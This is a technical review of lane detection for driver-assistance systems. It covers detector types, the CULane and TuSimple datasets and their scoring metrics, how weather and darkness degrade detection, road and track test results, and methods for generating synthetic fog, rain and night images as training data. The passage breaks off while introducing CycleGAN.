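# Generating bad-weather and night driving images to improve lane detection

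## What a lane detector does and how it is scored

A lane detector is a model, now almost always a neural network, that finds the painted lines bounding traffic lanes in images from a vehicle's camera and returns the position of each line. Driver-assistance systems use those positions to warn a driver who is drifting, or to steer. The networks learn from photographs in which people have marked the lines by hand. Most of those photographs show clear daylight, and detectors perform worse in rain, snow, fog, dusk and darkness ("adverse conditions").

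One way to improve lane detection in bad weather and at night is to reuse daylight photographs. A formula, a simulator or a generative model changes the weather or the light in a photograph, and the detector trains on the altered image with the original lane labels. Whether this works depends partly on what exactly a lane label records and how many pixels of error a score allows.

### From an image to a steering command

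Planning software computes the path to drive, normally the centreline between two lane lines. To do this, it needs each line as a separate object in a form it can calculate with, not just a picture of where the paint is. *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes two such forms: an ordered list of points and the equation of a curve. Both are in pixel coordinates, so a further step projects them onto the road using the camera's position, angle and lens data. The usual projection assumes flat ground, so on a hill it makes parallel lines spread apart or run together even when the detector has found every line correctly.

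Several driver-assistance functions use a lane detector's output. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, defines lane departure warning as alerting the driver when the car drifts over the markings, lane keeping assist as steering it back, and lane centring assist as steering continually to keep it in the middle of the lane. *J3048 202402* (2024), from the engineering standards body SAE, describes lane keeping as a temporary intervention for when the driver has neither signalled nor corrected the drift. It lists bad weather and the condition of the lane lines among the things that may affect how the function operates. A warning system that misses a line fails to give one warning, but a centring system that receives a misplaced line may steer towards the wrong place.

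*Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) divides automated lane centring into lane detection, lateral control and actuation. The detector finds the lines in the current frame, the controller treats the lane centre as a series of waypoints and computes a steering angle, and the actuator turns the wheel. The next frame shows the road from the car's new position, so an error in one frame changes the detector's later input.

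### Four families of detector

Sato and Chen sort lane detectors by how the network represents a line. Other surveys divide the field slightly differently, and some have a separate group for methods that find individual points and then join them.

**Segmentation** detectors classify every pixel as lane line or background, then turn the marked pixels into curves. SCNN, which Pan, Shi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Spatial As Deep*, predicts a probability map for each of four lines, picks the most probable position every 20 rows and connects the positions with smooth curves. It also passes information along the rows and columns of its internal feature maps, which helps it infer the hidden parts of a line from the visible parts. Classifying every pixel takes a lot of computation, most of it on background pixels.

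**Row-wise classification** divides the image into a coarse grid. For each lane line, the network picks the one cell in each row that the line passes through. This requires far fewer decisions than classifying every pixel, and Sato and Chen cite a detector of this type that processes more than 300 images per second. The method works poorly for lines that run nearly horizontally across the image, because such a line passes through several cells in the same row.

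**Anchor-based** detectors start from a set of candidate straight lines called anchors. For each anchor, the network predicts the probability that it belongs to a real lane line and the sideways offsets needed to fit it to that line. Two widely used examples are *CLRNet* (2022) and its successor *CLRerNet* (2023). *GFSR* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) builds on both. Its detector refines 192 anchors of 72 points each, drops those with low confidence and removes duplicates. Removing duplicates can also delete one half of a double solid line, as *LDTR* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) points out. Confidence is also a poor guide to position. Wang and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.40 between a candidate's confidence and its overlap with the labelled line, which their method raised to 0.69.

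**Curve-fitting** detectors predict the coefficients of a polynomial or a spline. They predict so few numbers that OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, can run one on a smartphone-like device. They are less accurate, because a small error in one coefficient can displace a long stretch of the curve. Sato and Chen cite a finding that these detectors are biased towards straight lines, since most lines in the training data are straight.

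### TuSimple and CULane

Researchers mostly use two public datasets. TuSimple dates from a 2017 competition and holds 6,408 labelled images of US highways. According to He and colleagues, 3,268 are for training, 358 for validation (tuning a model during development) and 2,782 for the final test. Each labelled image is one frame from a 20-frame clip. *Datasets for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the recordings cover different times of day but only good weather.

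CULane is about twenty times larger and much messier. Pan and colleagues mounted cameras on six vehicles in and around Beijing, recorded more than 55 hours of video and extracted 133,235 frames, with 88,880 for training, 9,675 for validation and 34,680 for testing. Wang and colleagues removed near-identical frames before training, which left 55,698 training images.

Pan and colleagues divided the test images into a normal category and eight difficult ones: crowded, night, no line, shadow, arrow, dazzle light, curve and crossroad. The difficult categories make up 72.3% of the test images. Night is the only adverse condition among them, and no category is specifically for rain, snow or fog.

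Where a vehicle covered a lane line or the paint had worn away, Pan and colleagues' annotators still drew the line, inferring its position from the surroundings. A CULane label therefore records where the line runs, whether or not any paint is visible. Pan and colleagues reasoned that people infer such lines easily and that a car needs them. They also noted that TuSimple and the other datasets of the time left such lines unlabelled. By 2024, He and colleagues reported that most datasets labelled lines in full, even under heavy occlusion or extreme weather. This convention matters for generated weather because a label over a line buried by snow can still be correct, though the detector must then infer the line from the rest of the image.

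The scores also depend on which lines the annotators labelled. They labelled at most four per image and left out lanes beyond a barrier, so a correctly detected fifth line counts as an error.

### Precision, recall and F1

To score a detector on CULane, the evaluation draws each predicted line and each labelled line as a band 30 pixels wide. For a predicted and a labelled line it computes the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two bands share divided by the area they cover together. It then pairs predictions with labels one to one, so that no label counts twice. A pair whose IoU exceeds a set threshold is a true positive (TP). A prediction without such a partner is a false positive (FP), and a label without one is a false negative (FN). From these counts follow:

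- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of predictions that are right
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of labelled lines that the detector found
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), their harmonic mean

Suppose the test images contain 100 labelled lines, and a detector makes 90 predictions, of which 75 match. It has 15 false positives and 25 false negatives, so precision is 75/90, or about 0.83, recall is 75/100, or 0.75, and F1 is about 0.79. If a higher confidence threshold removes the ten least certain predictions, three of which were correct, the detector is left with 80 predictions and 72 matches. F1 rises slightly, to 0.80, although the detector now misses three more lines. Comparisons between detectors should therefore include precision and recall as well as F1.

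The IoU threshold is easier to grasp as a distance. Take two parallel bands of equal length, 30 pixels wide, and shift one sideways by d pixels. They share a strip 30 − d wide and together cover a strip 30 + d wide, so

IoU = (30 − d) / (30 + d).

Yang and colleagues use the same expression, summed over pairs of points, to train their detector. A shift of 10 pixels gives an IoU of 20/40, exactly the 0.5 threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the largest allowed shift is about 4.3 pixels, in an image 1,640 pixels wide. The distance d is measured at right angles to the line, so a slanted line can shift further horizontally before it falls below the threshold. Moving a 45-degree line 10 pixels horizontally gives a d of only about 7 pixels and an IoU of roughly 0.62.

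F1@50 and F1@75 are the F1 scores at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75. F1@50 mostly shows whether the detector found the line at all, and F1@75 whether it put the line in the right place. F1@75 is important for label reuse, which means training on a generated image with the original photograph's labels. If the generator moves a painted line by five pixels and the label does not move, the error is larger than the 0.75 threshold allows.

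Pan et al. reported an F1 for SCNN of 80.9 at a threshold of 0.3 and 71.6 at the stricter 0.5. Papers do not always state the threshold clearly. He et al. give CULane's threshold as 0.75, whereas the headline figures in the literature use 0.5.

A third measure, mF1, averages F1 over the ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. *CLRNet* introduced it for lanes, and the smallest version of that detector scored 79.58 on F1@50, 62.21 on F1@75 and 55.23 on mF1. *[Re] CLRNet* (2023), a replication, recommends mF1 because it covers every level of precision in placing the line. However, at 0.95 the formula above allows a shift of less than one pixel, which is probably more precise than any hand-drawn lane label, so the top of the range may measure the annotators' accuracy as much as the detector's.

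TuSimple scores predictions point by point. A predicted point is correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the labelled point in the same row, and accuracy is the share of points that are correct. A line counts as found when at least 85% of its points are correct. The 20-pixel margin, in images 1,280 pixels wide, is generous compared with CULane's 10 pixels in images 1,640 pixels wide. None of these scores measures how well a car would drive using the detector's output.

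### Where accuracy stands

Detectors score almost the same on TuSimple. *DiffusionLane* (Zhou and Shao, 2025) compares several, and all of them, including SCNN from 2017, reach between 95.37% and 96.89% accuracy. CULane leaves more room to distinguish detectors. Wang and colleagues reported an F1@50 of 81.46 and an F1@75 of 65.01 in May 2026, and the table compares their best version with SCNN.

| CULane test category | SCNN, Pan and colleagues | GFSR, Wang and colleagues |
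|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.6 | 94.27 |
| Crowded | 69.7 | 80.22 |
| Night | 66.1 | 76.55 |
| No line | 43.4 | 55.39 |
| Shadow | 66.9 | 83.53 |
| Arrow | 84.1 | 90.50 |
| Dazzle light | 58.5 | 75.99 |
| Curve | 64.4 | 77.71 |
| Crossroad (false positives) | 1,990 | 880 |
| All images (F1@50) | 71.6 | 81.46 |

Eight years of work have raised the night score by more than ten points, but it is still almost 18 points below the normal score. The "no line" category is even harder. Crossroads have no lane lines to find, so they are scored by a count of false positives instead of an F1 score.

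Most of that progress came early. The strongest version of CLRerNet averaged 81.43 over five training runs in 2023, and Zhou and Shao reached 81.32 in October 2025. Wang and colleagues report a gain over CLRerNet of 0.34 points, but they measured it against a weaker version that scored 81.12. The gain over the strongest version is 0.03 points. Changes to the network now tend to raise scores very little. In *Structure-Enhanced Features and Quality-Aware Dynamic Anchor Scoring for Robust Lane Detection* (2026), two added modules raised one detector's score from 78.95 to 79.09 and another's from 76.58 to 76.75.

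Differences of that size are hard to tell from chance variation in training. *CLRerNet* retrained one version of the older CLRNet with its own code and confidence threshold and got an average score of 80.67, while the original paper reported 80.13. A claim that generated images add a few tenths of a point to the overall CULane score therefore needs support from repeated training runs. It also needs results by category, because a real improvement at night can nearly vanish in an average over all the test images.

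### Domain gap and data augmentation

All these scores come from detectors tested on the same kind of images they trained on. The domain gap is the difference between the images a model trained on and those it is later used on, and it can lower a score by far more than any choice of network raises it. In *Vision-Language Truck Driving Advisories Grounded in Provincial Rules and Forecast Risks* (2026), CLRerNet trained on TuSimple scored 96.17% on TuSimple's test images but 65.00% on a new dataset that includes rain and night driving. Some of that drop reflects harder roads, since a CLRerNet trained on the new dataset scored only 86.78% there. The remaining gap of nearly 22 points comes from training on TuSimple instead of the new dataset.

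Accuracy can understate how much worse a detector performs on images unlike its training data. Zhou and Shao also tested detectors on CARLANE, a benchmark for moving from simulated to real roads, after training them only on the simulated images. On the benchmark's mixed subset, CLRNet had an accuracy of 84.44% but a false-positive rate of 39.62%. A slightly larger CLRNet, trained and tested on TuSimple, had a false-positive rate of 2.27%.

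The usual defence is data augmentation, in which the software randomly changes each image during training so that the network trains on more variety than the camera recorded. Wang and colleagues flip, rotate, scale and shift their images, vary the colours, and add blur and compression artefacts. Flipping or rotating an image moves the lane lines, so the software has to apply the same change to the labels, but the labels stay correct when only the colours change. Generated weather is meant to change the image much more while still keeping the original labels. Colour variation can darken a photograph, but it cannot add the glare of headlights on wet asphalt or make the far end of a lane line fade into fog.

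## How rain, snow, fog and darkness cause lane detectors to fail

Bad weather lowers a lane detector's score for two reasons. The image may hold less information about the lane, because fog has reduced the contrast between paint and asphalt or snow covers the paint. Or the information may still be there, but the detector has trained on too few similar images to use it. More training images can fix only the second problem.

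One way to test whether an image contains enough information to locate a lane line is to see whether a person can draw the line on it. The line need not be visible, because people can infer hidden lines, as CULane's annotators did, and a detector can learn to do the same. If nothing in the image shows where the line is, extra training can only teach the detector to guess from where lanes usually run, though those guesses may score well on straight roads.

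### Fog

The standard model of daytime fog is Koschmieder's law, which dates from 1924. Nie, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Foggy Lane Dataset Synthesized from Monocular Images for Lane Detection Algorithms*, use it to add fog to photographs, and it also explains why lane lines fade:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here I is the brightness the camera records at a pixel, and J is the brightness the same spot would have in clear air. The fraction of light that gets through the fog, t, depends on the distance d and the extinction coefficient β, which measures how thick the fog is. A is the brightness of the skylight that the fog scatters towards the camera. The first term is the dimmed light from the road, and the second is the scattered skylight, which makes the road look paler.

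Paint and the asphalt beside it are at almost the same distance, so they share the same t and the same veil. Subtracting one from the other removes the veil:

I(paint) − I(asphalt) = t × (J(paint) − J(asphalt))

The difference in brightness therefore shrinks exponentially with distance. The table shows this for β = 0.03 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 100 metres. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, with asphalt at 0.25, paint at 0.75 and skylight at 0.90.

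| Distance | t | Asphalt | Paint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 10 m | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| 40 m | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 80 m | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.05 |

At 80 metres, the lane line and the road are both nearly as bright as the fog, and they differ by about 12 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. The near end of the line is still easy to see, but a car at 45 mph covers 40 metres in two seconds, so it will soon reach the faded stretch.

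In principle, software could reverse the formula and recover the clear image: J = (I − A(1 − t)) / t. At 80 metres, this divides by 0.09, which multiplies both the contrast and the camera's noise by 11. A network can learn to respond to the line if the noise is much smaller than 0.05, because the line is still in the image. If the noise is larger, the network has to extend the line from its nearer part.

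The law assumes uniform fog and constant skylight. At night, the fog scatters light from the car's own headlights rather than from the sky or sun, and it is brightest where the beams point.

### Rain

Rain interferes with the image on the road, in the air and on the windscreen.

By day, a film of water makes asphalt shinier, so the road reflects the sky, other vehicles and a low sun. These reflections can hide lane paint or look like it. At night, water makes the paint itself even harder to see. Road markings contain optical elements, usually glass beads, that are retroreflective, meaning they return a headlight's beam towards the car. *Effects of the Wet Retroreflectivity and Luminance of Pavement Markings* (2019) explains that water bends light differently from air, so a submerged marking sends much of the beam away from the camera. The line loses contrast, especially at longer distances.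 A study for the Virginia Department of Transportation also attributes the loss to water flooding the markings' optics. It measured how far away older drivers could see an edge line, so the loss affects eyes as well as cameras. The wet road also reflects street lamps and oncoming headlights as long bright smears.

Falling raindrops blur into short streaks during each camera exposure, and dense rain makes distant parts of the scene hazy, much as thin fog does. Spray from other vehicles can be worse than the rain itself. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the things that hide lane lines from production cars.

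A drop on the windscreen acts as a small, badly focused lens in front of the camera. It blurs one patch of the image and can make a lane line seen through it look bent. Drops move and wipers sweep them away, so the affected patches change from frame to frame. A detector that finds a line in one frame may lose it in the next, even though the road has hardly changed.

### Snow

When snow hides the lane markings, only indirect evidence of the lane remains in the image. *SnowyLane* (2025) uses infrastructural elements to locate the lane on snow-covered rural roads. This approach changes what the detector is trained to find, whereas adding more images of snow-covered markings does not.

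Snow also adds edges that a detector can mistake for lane lines. Like lane lines, dark tyre tracks are long, contrast with the snow around them and converge towards the horizon. A snowplough leaves a ridge along each side of its path, and melting snow leaves an irregular border. These edges follow the paths of vehicles or the plough, which may not match the marked lane. A generated snow scene with a clean white covering and no tracks lacks these misleading edges.

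### Darkness and glare

A camera counts photons, and the count fluctuates by roughly its square root, so darker images are noisier relative to their signal. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons varies by about 1%, while one that collects 100 varies by about 10%. Amplifying the signal also amplifies the noise. A longer exposure collects more light, but at 45 mph the car moves about 0.67 metres in a thirtieth of a second, which blurs the nearby road.

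Headlights also light distant paint weakly. For a beam of given intensity, the light reaching the road falls with the square of the distance, so paint at 80 metres receives a quarter of the light it would at 40. With so little light, the condition of the paint matters a great deal. Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness*, tested camera systems in Texas and Minnesota and found that they detected brighter markings from further away. Repainting an old four-inch line at the same width substantially improved its detection. Training data cannot provide this kind of improvement, because it comes from the repainted road sending more light to the camera.

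Glare, like darkness, can erase the difference between paint and asphalt in an image. An oncoming headlight or a low sun can drive pixels to their maximum value, and once both surfaces reach it, no later processing can separate them. Light scattered inside the lens and windscreen also reduces contrast in the surrounding pixels. At dusk, the frame may contain both a bright sky and a dark road, and an exposure that suits one will be wrong for the other.

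### How few bad-weather images the datasets contain

Only 14% of the images in CULane's training set, about 12,400, show night scenes, according to *Lane Detection in Low-light Conditions Using an Efficient Data Enhancement* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020). Nie and colleagues found no foggy weather in CULane or in another driving dataset, A2D2. A third dataset, VIL-100, has just 300 hazy images.

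Images of snow are even scarcer. Some public datasets, such as BDD100K and TTLane, include rain and a few images of falling snow, but *SnowyLane* found no snow-covered roads in them. Earlier researchers photographed such roads, but their images are not public and contain no lane information. *SnowyLane* mentions rain in TuSimple, whereas the survey *Datasets for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving* lists only good weather for that dataset. *HG-Lane* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the general shortage of bad-weather images to the rarity of such weather and the cost of annotating new images.

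Two results suggest that the shortage of training images accounts for more of the failure in some conditions than in others. In fog, which CULane lacks, Nie and colleagues raised SCNN's F1 from 11.09 to 70.41 on their densest generated fog by training on similar images. They made the foggy test images from CULane's normal category, where SCNN usually scores about 90, so the remaining gap of about 20 points roughly indicates how much the fog hid the lanes. At night, which CULane already covers to some extent, Liu and colleagues added 13,000 generated low-light images and raised another network's score only from 67.1 to 69.4. The comparison favors fog, because the same formula produced both the training and the test fog, while the night test used real photographs. Still, a detector already trained on 12,400 night images has less to learn from additional ones.

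### Missed, displaced and invented lanes

A lane detector can miss a line, put it in the wrong place or detect a line that does not exist. Fog, worn paint and dark roads mainly cause misses. The detector can misplace a line when there are drops on the glass or when it has to estimate the line's far end. Tyre tracks, reflections and ridges of snow cause false detections.

A missed line is often the least dangerous of these errors. If the other line is visible, the planning software can follow it at a fixed distance. If both lines disappear briefly, it can continue along the last known path. If they stay missing, the system should stop steering and return control to the driver, which is safe only if the driver notices in time.

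A displaced line gives no such warning. When the car aims for the midpoint between two lines, an error in one of them moves the target by half as much. If a detector mistakes a tyre track one metre inside the lane for the right-hand line, the target moves half a metre to the left. A car 1.9 metres wide has about 0.9 metres to spare on each side of a 12-foot lane, so this shift takes up more than half of the left-hand margin. If both lines shift the same way, the target moves by the full error.

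A false lane line can lead the car out of its lane entirely. In the Minnesota tests, Pike and colleagues watched one system follow the painted markings of an exit ramp towards the area between the ramp and the main road before switching off.

F1 does not reflect these differences. The formula from the previous section is equivalent to F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so an invented line (a false positive) and a missed line (a false negative) carry equal weight. A line displaced beyond the IoU limit counts as both. A smaller displacement does not lower F1@50, even though ten pixels cover six times as much road at 60 metres as at 10.

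### Track and road tests

The clearest rain test comes from the American Automobile Association, a US motoring organisation. For its *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), researchers drove four 2020-model cars at 45 mph along a marked lane about 1,900 feet long, in daylight and on a dry road. A nozzle sprayed one litre of water a minute over the windscreen while the wipers ran at a middle speed. Each car made four runs with the spray and four without, and the driver kept only a light touch on the wheel.

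The car crossed a lane marker in 11 of the 16 wet runs (69%). The Volkswagen Tiguan left the lane in all four of its wet runs. The Toyota RAV4 left it in two, but it had also done so in one of its four dry runs. The Buick Enclave weaved from side to side even in dry conditions, and the spray made its swings larger and more frequent. The Hyundai Santa Fe drifted left at first and then drove much as it had without water.

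Four runs per car are too few for a reliable failure rate, and AAA's key findings give no comparable percentage for the dry runs. The test also left out wet asphalt, spray from traffic and darkness. It does show that water on the glass can be enough to disrupt lane keeping on a clearly marked road. In a separate AAA test, dirt and insects stamped onto the glass around the cameras had little effect, possibly because dirt stays still while water distorts a different part of each frame.

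Tests on real wet roads gave less consistent results. *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather Phase 3*, by Boyapati, Eddy and Seitz for the US Federal Highway Administration, reports track tests run between September 2019 and June 2021. In the first round, two production cars drove on dry asphalt, on wet asphalt by day and on wet asphalt at night with glare. Where the left-hand line disappeared for more than 100 feet, both cars followed the right-hand line in every dry run and every wet daytime run. At night, one car failed once in ten runs. It stopped steering and drifted left at about two feet per second, and would have left the road in under a second if the driver had not taken over.

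In another scenario, a marked lane closure, both cars seemed to do better on wet roads than on dry ones. One car changed lanes correctly in six of ten dry runs, all ten wet daytime runs and six of nine wet night runs. The other crossed a solid line by more than five feet in every dry run but did much better in the wet. Wet asphalt is darker, which may make paint stand out by day, but the tests did not isolate this effect.

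The winter round compared a production car that relied mainly on cameras with a prototype that used lidar (a laser scanner) and a detailed map. Each made seven runs per condition, and the table lists how many succeeded.

| Task and road condition | Camera-based car | Lidar and map prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Keep lane, clear road | 7 | 7 |
| Keep lane, tyre ruts over buried markings | 0 | 6 |
| Keep lane, ploughed strip with buried markings | 7 | 7 |
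| Keep lane, ice | 7 | 7 |
| Change lane, between ruts | 0 | 6 |
| Change lane, from clear road into ruts | 0 | 7 |

The zeros cover two different failures. In the lane-keeping runs over tyre ruts, the camera-based car did not find the markings and would not start steering. When it changed lanes from clear road into ruts, it was already steering and ended up straddling two lanes in all seven runs. At a snowy junction, a ridge of snow caused the same car to move into the neighbouring lane. The failure to start steering was inconvenient, but the other two errors could have caused a collision.

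The car's success on the ploughed strip is odd, because snow covered the markings there too. Perhaps it followed the edges left by the plough, which happened to run along the lane. If so, it succeeded by using the same kind of false edge that misled it elsewhere. The prototype avoided this problem by not relying on paint, but it had other failures. In one run it calculated that it was more than 80 feet off its path when it was only about five feet off.

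Wang, Wang and colleagues analysed more than 200 hours of driving on public roads in Florida and over 80 hours contributed by drivers elsewhere, covering more than 60 car models. They counted a deviation of over 0.25 metres from the lane centre as an anomaly, and a deviation of over 0.65 metres, or any disengagement, as a critical failure. In good conditions the cars stayed within 0.2 metres of the centre. Even without bad weather, the low contrast between white lines and pale concrete caused one car to swing 0.4 metres to the right and then 0.8 metres to the left while a lorry was passing on that side.

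The researchers linked failure most strongly to faded markings, low contrast and sharp curves. Weather was not among these factors, but that does not show it is harmless, since much of the driving took place in Florida, where snow is rare. They also measured each car's position with OpenPilot's camera-based model, so conditions that impair the car's lane detection can also make the measurements less accurate.

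Their data also include two Hyundai Ioniq 5 failures that a better detector, trained on generated rain, would not fix. In one sharp bend, the car drifted 1.2 metres wide because its steering could not build up fast enough. In another run, an Ioniq 5 drifted 0.4 metres at a merge even though the system had detected the lines clearly. A Ford Mach-E stayed centred where a lane split off and the markings changed. Wang, Wang and colleagues suspect that its planning software followed the unchanged line on the left.

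### Robustness benchmarks

Robustness benchmarks test the lane detector alone on deliberately difficult images, whereas road tests evaluate the whole car. *LanEvil* (2024) tested five lane detectors on "environmental illusions" such as shadows and road damage. Accuracy fell by 5.37 percentage points on average and F1 by 10.70. F1 probably fell further because each line counts as either matched or missed, so one badly placed stretch can make the whole line count as missed. Shadows did the most harm, lowering performance by 7.39 points, compared with 2.49 for road damage. These results are better evidence of how false edges affect detectors than of how weather does.

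*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested 30 models that turn camera images into a view of the scene from above. All of them did worse when the images were corrupted, for example by darkness, fog or snow. Models with similar scores on clean images differed in how well they handled each corruption. This is a reason not to choose a lane detector for bad weather by its clear-weather score, although the models tested were not lane detectors.

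Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark for lane detection in bad weather, with 5,000 images for each of six conditions. When they trained CLRNet only on normal images, it scored an F1@50 of 87.28 on normal test images, 75.62 at dusk, 71.48 in rain, 62.67 at night, 58.31 in fog and 51.79 in snow. Their own image generator produced all the test images except the normal ones, so the drops may partly reflect the generator's flaws, and the order of difficulty could differ on real roads.

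In this benchmark, training on more clear daylight images did not make up for the lack of fog and night images. Zhao and colleagues also tried a training set of normal images one-sixth the size of the one that produced the scores above. Compared with this smaller set, the larger one raised the normal score by more than four points, but the fog score hardly changed and the night score fell from 70.09 to 62.67.

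## Adding fog by formula and turning day into night with adversarial networks

Two methods of changing the weather or light in a labelled photograph are older than diffusion models and still in use. Physical rendering uses a formula to calculate how fog or rain would change each pixel. It leaves every lane line in place but omits much of what real weather does to a scene. Adversarial translation trains a neural network on real photographs of two conditions, such as day and night, until it can turn one into the other. The network captures more of the look of night or rain than a formula does, but it can move or erase lane lines.

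### From a clear photograph to a foggy one

Nie and colleagues created FoggyCULane by adding fog to CULane images with Koschmieder's law. Under this law, the fraction of light that gets through the fog, t, shrinks exponentially with distance. Applying the law requires a distance for every pixel, but CULane contains only ordinary photographs, so they first had to estimate those distances.

Nie and colleagues estimated depth with Monodepth2, a neural network that needs only a single image. During training, the network predicts the depth of every pixel in a video frame, and a second network predicts how the camera moved between that frame and the next. Software uses both predictions to redraw the first frame with pixels from the second. Any mismatch with the real frame means that the depth or the movement was wrong, so training requires no measured distances. The team used a version trained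 on KITTI, a set of driving recordings from Germany, to estimate depth in the Beijing photographs.

The scale of a scene cannot be determined from one camera's video alone, because the frames would look the same if every distance and every camera movement doubled. Nie and colleagues therefore used relative depth, l′, which runs from 0 to 1. They argued that this was enough because the fog only has to thicken with distance.

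The next step converts depth into transmission. The printed formula, t′ = 1 − exp(−β(1 − l′)), makes the fog thinner as β rises, although the paper's text says a larger β means thicker fog. The images did get foggier, so the formula is probably misprinted. It would give the fog's share of each pixel, 1 − t, if l′ stood for nearness instead of depth.

Finally, the software mixes each pixel with the brightness of the skylight in the proportions t and 1 − t. Nie and colleagues chose β values of 2, 3 and 4 by trial, because lower values gave almost invisible fog and higher ones hid too much. They processed 35,817 photographs at all three densities, producing 107,451 foggy images. Of these, 49,596 are for training and come from 16,532 of CULane's 88,880 training photographs.

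Each foggy image keeps the lane labels of the original photograph, and they still fit because the fog formula changes only colours. An error in the depth can make a lane line fade too early or too late, but it cannot move the line.

### Depth errors and uneven fog

Relative depth makes it impossible to state the fog's thickness in metres of visibility. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) contrasts FoggyCULane's β values with those of Foggy Cityscapes, an earlier dataset that uses distances in metres from a pair of cameras. The Foggy Cityscapes values are 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre, which correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres. FoggyCULane's values of 2, 3 and 4 correspond to no particular visibility, so a test on its images cannot show at what visibility a detector starts to fail. If the software scales each photograph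 separately, the same β also produces different fog in different places. For example, a street that ends at a wall 50 metres away would get the same range of fog as an open highway.

Tang, Zhao and Qiu (2024), in *A Foggy Weather Simulation Algorithm for Traffic Image Synthesis*, recovered the scale of the relative depth map from the camera's height. Their software finds the pixels that show level ground and uses the map to calculate the camera's height above each one. It then divides the camera's real height by the median of these calculated heights. If the median is 0.5 units and the real height is 1.5 metres, one unit is three metres. They could then choose a visibility in metres and calculate β from it. The method depends on knowing the camera's height and having enough road in view.

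Some newer networks estimate depth directly in metres. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) uses one of these, Depth Pro, instead of lidar. Lidar measures scattered points, and filling the gaps between them gave impossible distances in the sky. Depth Pro put the sky more than two kilometres away, far enough for fog to hide it completely.

Even when a depth map has the right scale, local errors in it change how visible a lane line is. In the fog from the earlier table (β = 0.03 per metre), if the depth map puts a stretch of road at 60 metres when it is really at 40, the difference in brightness between paint and asphalt falls to 0.08 instead of 0.15. Nie and colleagues criticised Foggy Cityscapes for errors of this kind, especially close to the camera.

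The approach that takes the least computation skips depth estimation. *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) assigns distance by height in the image, from zero at the bottom edge to 160 metres at the top. On a real road, distance increases slowly near the bottom of the image and very quickly near the horizon. If the horizon crosses the middle of the image and the nearest visible asphalt is five metres away, a point halfway between the bottom edge and the horizon is 10 metres away, but this method treats it as 40. With β = 0.03, a lane line there would keep 30% of its contrast instead of 74%.

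Uniform fog is a simplification too. Ding and Mota (2025), in *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images*, note that real fog often varies across a scene, and they assume only that it is uniform locally. A bank of fog 30 metres ahead can hide the far lane lines while the near road stays clear, and a single β can't reproduce that. Ding and Mota also recorded about 34,000 frames of driving in real fog, using cameras whose response to light they had calibrated in a laboratory. They call this calibration a prerequisite for applying the scattering model correctly. Koschmieder's law describes light, whereas an ordinary image file stores values the camera has already adjusted for display.

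A foggy image made by formula also keeps the hard shadows, dry asphalt and unlit headlights of the original clear-day photograph. The method is still popular because it is simple. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (August 2026) uses Koschmieder's law because few public datasets record fog density.

### Rain in the air and water on the road

Rain takes more calculation than fog, because the larger drops appear as separate streaks. In *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) draw streaks only for drops large and close enough to fill a pixel, which are about 1.2% of drops in rain of 50 millimetres an hour. They render the rest as a thin fog that thickens with the rainfall rate. Doubling the rate raises the fog's extinction coefficient by about 59%.

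A particle simulator uses the camera's settings and the car's speed to calculate where each larger drop falls while the shutter is open. The software then picks a matching streak from an image library and stretches it to fit. To set the streak's brightness, it has to estimate the lighting outside the photograph, because a drop collects light from a field about 165 degrees wide, much wider than the camera's view. Finally, it blurs the streak according to its distance and blends it into the image.

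The result has rain in the air above a dry road. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also wets the road, without training an image generator. It uses two existing networks, one to estimate depth and one to mark the ground pixels. The software mirrors the scene onto the ground, blurs the mirrored copy and blends it in. A random pattern of blotches on the ground determines where puddles form, and the software adds waves and ripples to their reflections. It then overlays fog and ten layers of rain streaks, each for a different range of distances.

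This blending weakens lane lines. At the published setting, the reflection makes up about 75% of the road surface's colour. Because the reflection is blurred, it adds nearly the same colour to the paint and the asphalt beside it, so the difference between them shrinks to about a quarter of what it was. The formula also ignores that asphalt darkens when wet, so it could hide daytime lane lines more than real rain does.

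Tijink and colleagues tested whether such images help networks that label every pixel by type of object. Adding artificial rain to 30% of the training images raised one network's IoU on photographs of real rain by 10 points for roads and 13 points for pavements. A detector for objects such as cars and people showed no consistent gain. The result for roads is promising for lane detection, but a network can find the road without finding the paint on it. The method covers only daylight and leaves out drops on the lens, although water on the windscreen was enough to disrupt lane keeping in the AAA test.

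### Learning to translate day into night

Darkness is hard to write as a formula because a daytime photograph does not record which lamps would be on at night or where their light would fall. A network could learn this from pairs of photographs showing the same street by day and by night, with every vehicle in the same place, but nobody can collect such pairs on a busy road. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which needs only one collection of day photographs and another of night photographs, and these can show different places.

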